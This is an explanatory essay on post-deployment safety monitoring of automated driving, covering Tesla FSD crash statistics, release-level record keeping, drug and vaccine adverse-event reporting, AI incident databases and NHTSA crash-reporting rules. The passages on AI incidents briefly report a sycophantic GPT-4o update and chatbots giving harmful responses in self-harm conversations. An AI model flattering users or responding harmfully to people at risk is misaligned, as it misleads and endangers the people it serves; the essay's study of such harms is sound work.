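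In this comparison, Tesla counts its own crashes only when a restraint fires, but it compares them with crashes that need a tow truck, many of which set off no airbag. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. Tesla claimed at the time that cars on FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver, but Benedetti's figure was about three times. Tesla has since removed Autopilot from the calculation but still compares airbag crashes with tow-aways.

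Tesla says on its website that it chose the tow-away data because they come closest to its own definition, while the broader police data consist mostly of minor damage and the fatality data cover only the worst cases. That is a fair reason to choose the database, but it doesn't justify using every crash in it, because according to Reuters the same data show which crashes involved airbag deployment.

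The national average also includes many old cars. Reuters gives the average age as 4.1 years for Teslas and 12.8 for all US vehicles, and newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking and other features that prevent crashes. In Tesla's own 2025 data for people driving without FSD, its early cars without such features had 1.18 major collisions per million miles, compared with 0.51 for its cars that have them. The owners and roads may also differ, so the features may not explain the whole gap.

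Other parts of the benchmark are estimates based on Tesla's own fleet. Tesla found no national figures that separate highways from other roads as its own data do, so it applied the split it saw among manually driven Teslas. It also used the ratio of minor to major collisions in those cars to estimate the national rate of minor collisions, so its claim of seven times fewer minor collisions does not rest on a national count. Tesla acknowledges that these assumptions could raise or lower the average.

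Tesla argues that the better comparison is between Teslas on FSD and Teslas that people drive themselves, and that the national average only reinforces it. I agree that it is better, because the same sensors and definitions apply to both groups, but it shows a much smaller advantage for FSD. Koopman used Tesla's November 2025 figures to compare 8.9 million miles per major collision on FSD with 5 million for manually driven Teslas with modern safety features. FSD went 1.8 times as far per major collision as those Teslas, and 5.9 times as far as the national average of 1.5 million miles.

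The more detailed data that Tesla submitted in Europe also make it possible to correct for road type. In 2025, FSD's overall rate of major collisions was 61% lower than that of manually driven Teslas with modern safety features, but 63% of FSD's miles were on highways, compared with 46% of the manual miles. If the manually driven cars had driven the same number of miles as FSD on each type of road, at their own crash rates, they would have had about 753 major collisions. FSD had 382, which is 49% fewer.

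Even the 49% figure does not isolate FSD's own effect, because Tesla says it cannot currently adjust its fleet-wide data for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Tesla describes the results as associations, not proof of cause. Koopman points to reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which leaves some of the hardest miles to human drivers. He also suspects that people who pay for FSD may drive more carefully or live near better roads. He concluded that Tesla's public report showed nothing useful about FSD's safety. The European submission resolves his concern about road type, but not his doubts about drivers and conditions.

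Waymo's published comparisons avoid several of these problems. According to Reuters, Waymo compares its taxis with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the roads and neighbourhoods they use, and matches airbag crashes with airbag crashes. Waymo's task is easier in one respect, because no driver decides when to switch its software on.

### What to record for each release

An analyst can make these adjustments only if the developer has recorded the same details for miles as for crashes. If the developer records rain for crashes but not for miles, nobody can calculate a crash rate in rain. The table lists a reasonable minimum set of details to record.

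| Detail | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Full version number, plus driving mode and any stored preferences | Cars with the same version number can behave differently |
| Hardware | Generation of computer and cameras | A fault may affect only older cars |
| Place and time | Location, date and hour | Laws, seasons and daylight vary |
| Road type | A published category, such as limited-access highway | Drivers may use a new release on different roads |
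| Conditions | Weather, light, traffic and roadworks | Drivers may avoid the system when driving is hard |
| Supervision | Driver, trained operator, remote worker or nobody, and seconds since the software last had control | A person may have prevented or caused the crash |
| Training data | An identifier for the exact data set, its closing date and the triggers that supplied it | Several releases may share one bad source |

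For exposure, the developer can keep running totals instead of a detailed record of every trip. One total might be the miles that cars with a given computer drove on a given release on wet city streets at night. Groups this narrow contain few crashes, so the analyst will often have to combine them. Keeping separate totals is still useful because they are easy to combine later but can't be recovered from a broader total.

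The software version is the detail most often missing from public data. Tesla publishes its collision rates by year and quarter. In October 2025, cars using FSD had 15 major collisions in 13 million miles on local access roads, such as residential streets, or 1.16 per million miles. That is more than double the rate of 0.53 in the previous three months. The rate on busier city streets fell in the same month, and one odd result is not surprising among four road types and eight quarters. But if a new version did cause the increase, readers could not tell from these figures, because they combine all the versions on the road that month. NHTSA asks for the software version in crash reports but lets companies request that it stay confidential. Senator Markey's office says Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds details of its crashes.

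Clinics have long kept a similar record for vaccines. Manufacturers number each batch, and clinics note the number when they give a dose. If reports of harm cluster in one batch, investigators can find the unused doses and the people who received the rest. In 1955, for example, American health officials traced polio cases in newly vaccinated children to batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, that still contained live virus.

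A release number can serve the same purpose for software, except that releases are supposed to differ, while batches of a vaccine are supposed to be identical. A difference between batches therefore points to a manufacturing fault, but a new release is more like a new formula. A car may also run several releases in a year, whereas a vaccinated person keeps the dose they received, so the developer has to divide each car's miles at every update. Training data are more like a vaccine ingredient. If labellers mislabelled a set of railway-crossing clips in March, the developer needs to know every release that was trained on them, just as a manufacturer would need supply records to find every batch made with a contaminated ingredient.

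## Collecting reports of harm: what medicine does and what AI databases have copied

A developer that records every mile by release can still miss a harm that its sensors don't pick up. It then depends on people to notice the harm and report it. Drug regulators have collected such reports since the 1960s, after doctors linked thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. These reports are called spontaneous because people send them in when they notice a possible harm, not as part of a systematic search.

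### How a suspicion becomes a report

Suppose a man develops jaundice three weeks after starting a new blood-pressure tablet. The tablet may have caused it, or he may have caught a virus. In the United States, he, a relative or his doctor can report the case to the manufacturer or to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) without having to show that the tablet caused the jaundice.

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), an international standard that took effect in the EU in March 2026, sets four minimum requirements for a valid report: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspected medicine, and at least one adverse event or other observation, such as an overdose. A spontaneous report counts as a suspected reaction even if the reporter gives no opinion on the cause. The threshold is low because a doctor may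 see only one such case in a career, and the pattern becomes visible only when someone compares it with cases from dozens of other doctors.

American drug companies have to collect much more than the minimum. The fields in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* include the patient's age, weight and medical history, the dose, the dates of treatment, any other medicines, and the lot number. Two more record whether the harm eased after the patient stopped the drug and whether it came back when the patient restarted. These two fields provide some of the best evidence a single case can offer, because stopping or restarting a drug is a small experiment on one person.

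A company has 15 calendar days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include deaths, hospital admissions, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer form. For example, if the label mentions raised liver enzymes and a patient's liver tissue dies, the 15-day deadline applies. The company reports other adverse events quarterly for three years after approval and then once a year. It must also investigate the 15-day cases and keep its records for ten years. A company that files a report is not admitting that the drug caused the harm. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if its maker fails to report.

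FDA staff then screen the reports for potential signals and publish a list of new ones every quarter. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* states that a drug's appearance on this list means only that the agency is evaluating a possible risk. The evaluation may end with no action, a new warning on the label, restrictions on how doctors use the drug, a request for more data, or the drug's withdrawal.

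### FAERS, VAERS and VigiBase

For more than a decade, the FDA kept its drug reports in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). In March 2026 it moved them to a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is meant to replace separate databases for drugs, devices, food and other products. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year across seven databases. AEMS publishes reports as they arrive, whereas FAERS published them quarterly, so outsiders can look for patterns sooner. Many cases still never reach the FDA, and the reports still don't show how many people took a drug without harm.

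The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have run a separate American database for vaccines, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), since 1990. Health-care providers must report certain events after vaccination, and anyone may report others. Jim Laidler, an anaesthetist, once reported that a vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. His report stayed in the database until VAERS staff contacted him and he agreed to let them delete it.

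An open system like this can still find real harms. In 1998 American doctors began giving infants a new vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside another. Health officials estimated that doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and that 14 to 16 infants would develop the condition within a week of a dose by chance alone. VAERS contained only 11 such cases from the period the estimate covered. That was no more than chance would produce, but officials knew that VAERS receives only some of the cases, so the true number was probably well above 11. They recommended suspending the vaccine, controlled studies confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October.

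The number of reports also depends on people's reasons for sending them. A 2006 study in *Pediatrics* found that most VAERS reports about thimerosal, a vaccine preservative, were connected with lawsuits. In October 2026 the US health department announced a plan to pay doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects, according to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026). Payment may bring in cases that busy doctors now don't report. But reports would then increase even if vaccines caused no more harm, so anyone comparing reports from 2027 with those from 2025 would have to allow for the payments.

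Some reactions are too rare for one country to detect, so national authorities also send their reports to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish foundation, maintains it and supports more than 180 member countries and regions. The WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* page dates the programme behind the database to 1968, and a profile article, *VigiBase*, states that it held over 40 million reports by the end of 2024.

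### Searching health records

In active surveillance, analysts search health records for harm without waiting for anyone to suspect it. A 2007 law required the FDA to build such a system, and in 2016 the agency announced that its system, Sentinel, was operating at full scale. At that time it covered at least 100 million people, according to the FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access to the Sentinel System*.

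Sentinel relies heavily on insurance claims. Pharmacies bill insurers for the drugs they dispense, and hospitals bill them for treating patients, with a code for the diagnosis. The insurers and other data partners keep these records themselves, in a common format. The Sentinel Initiative's *Active Surveillance of Medical Product Use in the FDA's Sentinel* explains that an operations centre sends the same query to each relevant partner, and that the partners return their results with all direct identifiers removed.

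Insurance claims provide the exposure figures that spontaneous reports lack, because they also cover the patients who took a drug and stayed well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the FDA has 120 reports of liver failure in people taking a new drug. Those reports alone could mean that the drug is dangerous or just that many people take it. In the claims, analysts find that patients took the drug for a combined 200,000 years and that hospitals admitted 24 of them with liver failure, or 12 per 100,000 patient-years. Similar patients took an older drug for 400,000 years and had 16 admissions, or 4 per 100,000. The new drug's rate is three times as high, which gives the FDA a good reason to investigate. The Sentinel Initiative works on a much larger scale, reporting 1.5 billion person-years of data and 138.7 million people whose records are still growing.

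The CDC does something similar for vaccines through the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which it has run since 1990 with several large health-care organisations. Researchers link vaccination records to medical records and compare how often a condition occurs soon after a dose with how often it occurs at other times or in other patients.

Neither system makes reports unnecessary. Between 2016 and 2021, the FDA raised 330 safety concerns that Sentinel's analysis system might have addressed, but judged the system insufficient for 197 (about 60%), according to a Sentinel System presentation (2024). One of the main reasons was a lack of clinical detail. A claim might show that a patient went to hospital with a rash, but not what the rash looked like. Sentinel has since linked claims to fuller electronic health records for more than 20 million people.

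### How far the analogy with fleets holds

Most parts of a drug report have a counterpart in a fleet, but some fit better than others.

| Drug report | Fleet counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The driving system | Its behaviour changes with each release |
| Dose | Miles driven with the system engaged, and the driving mode | The car can log these exactly |
| Patient | People in the car and people near it | Bystanders did not choose the product |
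| Reporter | Driver, passenger, bystander, police officer or company | Often no independent professional is involved |
| Batch | The release | Batches should be identical, while releases should differ |

Dose is the medical concept that applies best to deployed AI systems, because their use can be recorded more precisely than a patient's use of a drug. A car can log the second at which its software took control, whereas a pharmacy record shows only that a patient collected 30 tablets, and the patient may have taken just half of them.

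The patient is harder to match, because someone who steps into a crosswalk may be exposed to the software without knowing it. The closest case in medicine is a baby whose mother took a drug during pregnancy. Sentinel can study some of these babies because it links mothers' and infants' records for 13.5 million deliveries. No such record exists for pedestrians. A fleet could estimate exposure by counting the people its cameras detect, but a release that detects pedestrians poorly would also undercount them.

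Doctors are also better placed to report harm than drivers or police officers are. A doctor sees many patients on competing drugs, usually has no stake in any of them and can recognise an unusual illness. A driver usually knows one car and may not know whether a sudden swerve was a fault or a response to something out of sight. Police officers see more crashes than drivers do, but they rarely see near misses.

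The analogy is weakest on timing, because a drug can stay the same for years while a software release may last only weeks. Under the American drug rules, a company has until 30 days after a quarter ends to report a non-serious event, so an event on the first day of the quarter might not reach the FDA for about four months. By then, a fleet could be running different software. The FDA can partly address this problem for drugs by requiring quarterly reports again after it approves a major change. A vehicle regulator could similarly restart a period of frequent reporting with each major release.

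The 15-day rule would need changes too. A drug company can decide whether an event is unexpected by checking it against the side effects listed on the label. An owner's manual may warn that a system can fail in heavy rain, but readers can't tell from a warning written for every release that the newest one fails in rain more often.

Each release also inherits data from its predecessors, which makes it harder to decide whether old reports still apply. If the developer retrains on a clip of a missed stop sign, the next release may no longer have that fault, and counting the old report against it would be unfair. But if the fault came from mislabelled examples that are still in the data set, the next release may have it too, and the old report is still relevant. An analyst needs the training record to tell which case applies. Drug safety has no equivalent problem, because reporting a side effect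 doesn't change the drug.

Telemetry, the data that vehicles send back automatically, gives fleets a large advantage over medicine. The FDA needed about nine years to turn billing records into a full-scale national system, while a fleet developer can have the crashes, the miles and the software version in one set of logs from the first day. The developer can also run a recorded scene through the old and new releases many times, which a doctor cannot do with a patient.

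A regulator could copy Sentinel's design, leaving the logs with the carmakers and sending each of them the same query. This would protect drivers' privacy and avoid moving huge amounts of data. But unlike the insurers that answer Sentinel's queries about drugs, carmakers would be answering questions about their own products, so the regulator would have to be able to check their answers against police and insurance records.

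Even good telemetry would not replace reports from people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Operators constantly monitor the data centres that run those services, whereas a car's triggers can miss a failure altogether.

### Reports about medical AI

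Reports about AI in hospitals are the closest existing test of whether the kind of reporting used for drugs works for software. The FDA collects these reports in MAUDE, its medical device database, and planned to move MAUDE into AEMS by the end of May 2026.

*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 MAUDE reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described harm and 66% described a hazard that could have led to it. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of the events. The study attributed 93% of the events to the device and 7% to the way people used it, but events attributed to use were about four times as likely to involve harm. This is a reason for every report about a Level 2 car to record what the person was doing as well as what the software did.

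The reports probably overrepresent failures that are easy to see. Staff notice at once when a scanner produces an unusable image, but if the software overlooks a small tumour in a clear image, nobody may know for a year, and by then few people would think to report the software. A small number of reports about wrong answers is therefore poor evidence that wrong answers are rare.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the MAUDE data on roughly 950 AI devices that reached the market between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the system was not good enough to assess the devices' safety. Part of the difficulty is that a device report describes a single event, while a model can lose accuracy gradually as a hospital's patients or equipment change, a decline that no single patient's case would show.

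### Public databases of AI incidents

Most AI systems are not medical devices, and the main public records of their harms come from the news. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and covers alleged harms and near harms involving any AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news stories from around the world. The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls potential dangers "hazards", so its monitor could class a robotaxi that stops just short of a child as a hazard, while the AI Incident Database could list it as an incident.

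These databases are good for learning what kinds of harm occur, but much less useful for finding out whether one product has become more dangerous. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that a typical entry is a news event, which may not involve a technical failure. Their example is a story about New Orleans police using facial recognition that the city had banned. The harm came from the police using the system rather than from a particular error it made.

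The number of entries also mixes three things, as Mengesha and colleagues explain:

entries = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that become entries

If the number of entries doubles, use may have doubled, the system may have become twice as harmful, or press attention may have doubled. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in their study of chatbots and self-harm, using estimates for American users.

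| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Separate individual cases in those OECD entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

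The almost tenfold rise in the OECD monitor's entries is a poor guide to how much the danger grew, because many of the entries were duplicates or general stories about chatbots, and they contained only three separate individual cases for 2025. The estimates suggest that harmful conversations became more common overall but each conversation about self-harm was less likely to go badly. If that is right, the number of AI Incident Database entries per harmful conversation rose about 3.6 times, which would reflect a change in coverage, not in the chatbots.

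These estimates are fragile. There is no public count of the conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues started from ChatGPT's user numbers and OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They multiplied the resulting number of conversations by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests of its own models. They then applied the result to every company's chatbots. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's test results, and if other chatbots improved less, the true fall was smaller. Allowing for rough errors in the inputs, the researchers estimated a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. The remaining cases were too close to classify.

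### Asking users directly

Dai and colleagues propose collecting reports from the people who use or are affected by a single AI system. An administrator, which could be the developer, a customer or an outside body, would combine the reports and act when they showed a pattern, much as VAERS staff do with vaccines. Dai and colleagues know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI, but they describe a hospital system that collected comments from health workers about software that writes up medical appointments. The reports could include the software's text and the worker's corrections, so the administrator could see the mistake.

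Complaints on social media already reveal some harms, and they helped OpenAI notice that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was sycophantic. That fault affected a great many people and produced funny screenshots. But a fault that affects only cars with one type of camera on unlit rural roads would produce few complaints, and they would be unlikely to spread.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), also recommends adverse event reporting for AI. It argues that existing regulators could act on many of the risks found this way without new powers specific to AI. So far, lawmakers have mostly copied medicine's reporting deadlines for companies. Sidhu and colleagues list a general limit of 15 days for serious incidents under the EU's AI Act, with 10 days for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California gives developers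 of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Neither law requires the authorities to publish individual reports, so outside researchers would not get the kind of access they have to the FDA's drug reports.

A fleet developer could collect better reports than most drug regulators do. If a driver pressed a button to complain about a sudden swerve, the car could attach the release number, the location and the previous 30 seconds of video. VAERS staff often have to contact a doctor or patient for comparable details. A cyclist beside the car would need a public web form that accepts a number plate, a place and a time. The developer could use these to find the matching recording before the car deletes it.

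## Crash-report databases for automated driving

American companies must report certain crashes involving driving automation under NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021. Before then, carmakers sent the agency quarterly reports on some deaths and injuries. According to NHTSA, those reports did not identify which cars had automation, and a company could leave out a death unless somebody alleged a defect. The order created the only national record of self-driving crashes. The order alerts NHTSA quickly to individual crashes, but it is poorly suited to judging whether a new software release is more dangerous than the last, mainly because it does not collect mileage and lets companies ask to withhold the software version.

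### Who reports, and when

Only companies that NHTSA names and serves with the order have to report crashes. There were 106 of them in May 2026. The list attached to the 2025 version of the order includes carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Bosch and NVIDIA. Private owners and drivers do not have to report.

The reporting rules cover a crash only if it happens on a public road and the system is engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The company's duties then depend on the outcome and the level of automation.

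| Outcome of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A tow-away with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
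| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The outcome that triggers a report can affect anyone in the crash. If a robotaxi clips a van and the van's airbag deploys, the operator has five days to report the crash, even if the robotaxi is undamaged.

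The five days are calendar days, counted from when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from the car's data, a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, and the company must report the allegation even if it hasn't verified it. As with drug reports, the threshold is low so that the regulator learns of crashes early. But a company that first learns of a January crash from a lawsuit in September reports it in September, so the public count for January can keep growing for months.

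If the company later learns something new about important details, such as the severity of an injury, it must send an update by the middle of the following month. NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA expects about 3,700 first reports a year on Level 2 systems and 5,400 on automated driving systems. These totals don't measure which technology is safer, because the reporting criteria for automated driving systems are much broader and many more cars have Level 2 systems.

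### What the 2025 amendment removed

The current version is the third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025. Under the previous version, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a road user such as a pedestrian, and had to send an update within ten days. They also had to report Level 2 crashes that led only to a tow, and every crash of an automated driving system, however slight. If two companies were responsible for the same car, both had to report its crashes. Companies with nothing to report had to confirm that every month.

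NHTSA dropped all of these requirements. It explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often began several days later. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly after a particularly serious crash. NHTSA kept reports for lesser crashes monthly rather than quarterly, partly because companies can change the software over the air.

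The loss of a few days is unlikely to matter much for monitoring a release that lasts several weeks, but the narrower triggers matter more. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports objected above all to the removal of tow-aways as a reporting trigger for Level 2 systems, and argued that the department should be strengthening the programme. The order no longer requires a report if a driver-assistance system steers a car into a ditch and the car needs a tow, but no airbag fires and nobody goes to hospital. The same crash involving a robotaxi would still require a report within five days.

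The old tow-away reports were probably far from complete. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that most Level 2 cars are privately owned and that a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may therefore report more crashes than one whose cars do not, even if its system is no worse. Still, tow-aways were the only Level 2 crashes in the database that fell between an airbag deployment and a dented bumper in severity, and without them an analyst has fewer crashes from which to detect a change.

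The new rule for minor damage could also hide some faults, such as a software release that makes a robotaxi brake hard for shadows, so that cars behind keep bumping into it at low speed. Because the other vehicle hit the robotaxi, the operator need not report a bump unless it injures someone, breaks an expensive sensor or meets another of the remaining triggers. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary. But after reading thousands of reports, it finds minor bumps less likely than other crashes to yield anything it can act on. That may well be true of a single bump, but this kind of fault would show up as a rise in the number of bumps.

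The triggers for reporting a crash changed in June 2025, so report counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable. A drop in reports that month would partly reflect the new triggers, regardless of how the software performed.

NHTSA estimates that the changes cut the industry's paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Based on its wage estimates, the remaining reports cost companies a total of about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $250 per report.

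### What companies can withhold

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions its developer designed it for, such as certain roads or weather), and the narrative, or written account of the crash. The company ticks a box beside the field and sends a supporting letter. For the narrative, it must mark the specific words it wants withheld. NHTSA then withholds the information until its chief counsel rules on the request.

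NHTSA receives the full report, so its staff can still compare versions. The restriction applies to everyone else, including state governments. NHTSA says it cannot legally share the withheld information with state governments.

When the software version is hidden in crash reports, outsiders can miss signs that a new release is more dangerous. Suppose a fleet has 100 reported crashes in July. At the start of August, the developer sends a new release to a tenth of the cars, chosen at random. Those cars have 20 crashes that month, and the rest have 90. The total has risen from 100 to 110, which could easily be chance. But if the reports include the version, an analyst can see that a tenth of the cars had 18% of the crashes, about twice the rate of the rest. The analyst doesn't need mileage for this comparison, as long as the two groups drove about equally.

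Researchers can't reliably work out the software version from the crash date either. NHTSA publishes only the month and year of each crash, and withholds the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number to protect privacy. In November 2026, for example, some Teslas had moved to FSD v15 while others were still on v14, so a Tesla crash from that month could have involved either version.

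Even when a company leaves the version field public, the entry may not identify a single release. The order describes the field as the name of the automation version, "such as a trade name or other designator", which need not be a full release number.

If a crash report hides the conditions the software was designed for, readers can't tell whether a car that crashed in thick fog failed in weather it was supposed to handle or was operating where it should not have been. They therefore can't tell whether the solution is better driving software or better limits on its use.

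In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports supports renewing the order but objects to the withholding of potentially critical details. It cites its own January 2026 survey, in which 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents involving their self-driving vehicles to regulators. The survey supports mandatory reporting but does not establish how much of the reported information should be public.

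NHTSA replies that federal law requires it to protect genuine business secrets, that it lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields, and that it will keep reviewing what it can release. The narrative may contain such secrets, for example how a system detects objects. There is less reason to hide the version name, at least for Tesla, whose owners can read the number on the car's screen. Researchers need the name to compare one release with the next, and competitors learn little from it.

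### Turning the reports into a crash rate

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the source of the IIHS figures given earlier, shows how much work it takes to use the database. The researchers wanted to compare Level 4 vehicles with human drivers, using reports from July 2021 to December 2024.

The researchers began with 1,692 records describing 977 separate incidents. Some incidents had more than one record because companies had filed updates as new records, and General Motors had filed its own report on each crash involving Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned. The researchers then excluded 239 incidents because the vehicle was not on a public road, a person was driving, or they did not consider the event a crash, such as a parking gate touching the car. They excluded two more because the narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 incidents.

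Most of these crashes were still too minor to compare with police records, because robotaxi companies had to report small scrapes that ordinary drivers would ignore. The three researchers read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no costly sensors or well-known company name. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, together 22% of the total. They counted both groups, which tends to make the robotaxis look worse.

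One check suggests the judgments were sensible. The companies reported police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest.

Of the 159 remaining crashes, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 50 involved Cruise vehicles and 20 involved other companies' vehicles. Only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Its cars were driverless in 64 of the 89 crashes. The table compares those 64 with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

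| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

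The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The Austin figure is very weak evidence, because one fewer crash would have halved it.

The mix of cities barely affects the overall figure, even though Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix and human drivers' miles were spread differently. At human drivers' crash rates in each city, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer and close to the overall figure.

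Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, though that difference could be due to chance. The study had too few crashes with cyclists (three) and pedestrians (one) to support a conclusion about either.

Crashes with injuries were 81% less common per mile, partly because robotaxis often have nobody in them. Of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed, 31 were empty. Of the crashes with empty cars, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with someone on board. Empty cars do reduce injuries, but that reduction is not evidence of better driving.

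The study's main weakness is its reliance on personal judgment about narratives that are often vague. Nearly all had some text removed, and companies withheld a few completely. The comparison with human drivers is also imperfect. The San Francisco figures for humans include Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate, and Arizona's police records include crashes with as little as $300 of damage, while the minimum in California and Texas is $1,000. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and nobody has the mileage data to adjust for this. The human average also includes people who are drunk or texting, so beating it does not prove that a system drives as well as a careful person.

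These problems could raise or lower the 68% figure, but they would have to be severe to remove the gap. Studies using insurance claims and other data have also found lower crash rates for Waymo. The 68% figure applies only to Waymo's driverless cars in those places and years.

A more basic limitation for monitoring releases is that the study pools crashes from three and a half years of software and came out in July 2026, about 19 months after the last crash it covers. Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but with only 16 crashes in 2023, the fall could be due to chance. The data also don't show which releases, if any, were responsible for it.

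Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable as fleets grow, and recommend changes that would let a researcher download the data and calculate a rate at once:

- Companies would report mileage every month, by place and by whether the vehicle was driverless or supervised.
- NHTSA would mark one main record for each crash, and give two robotaxis that hit each other the same incident number.
- The form would state who or what was driving immediately before impact, and separate a remote worker who steers the car from one who only advises it.
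- Standard codes for damage, injury and type of crash would match those in NHTSA's other databases.
- Companies could no longer withhold an entire narrative.

The 2025 amendment had already partly addressed the complaint about duplicates and trivial crashes. NHTSA says it will consider better ways to present the data, but it has refused to add mileage. It regards the order as an early-warning mechanism that was never meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. The agency can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation.

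But a rising crash rate is one reason to investigate, and NHTSA can't calculate crash rates from the reports alone. Its concern about burden is reasonable for makers of Level 2 cars that send back little data, but much less persuasive for robotaxi operators, which track every car, and for Tesla, which already publishes mileage totals.

### Harms that involve no crash

Several of the best-known robotaxi failures would not be reported under the order because they involved no collision. For example, Waymo issued a recall in 2025 after its vehicles illegally passed school buses, but the company knew of no collisions from those passes.

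No crash report is due when a stalled robotaxi blocks an ambulance, though the harm may be as serious as a fatal crash if a patient dies because of the delay. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes a July 2026 warning from the Department of Transportation that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public".

Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Driving through a construction zone would be reportable only if the car hit something or contributed to another vehicle's crash.

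NHTSA can also investigate incidents that are not crashes. It learns about them from consumer complaints, news stories and manufacturers, which must report safety defects they find. These sources worked in the school bus cases, but they depend on a camera, a witness who complains or the company's own monitoring. They also don't provide a consistent monthly count.

In 2026, some commenters on the order wanted companies to report near misses. NHTSA declined because it would increase the burden on companies. That is a fair objection to reporting near misses in general, since a large fleet may have thousands a day and companies would disagree about how close is too close. It is less convincing for passing a stopped school bus or obstructing an ambulance, because both are much rarer and easier to define, and somebody outside the company usually sees them.

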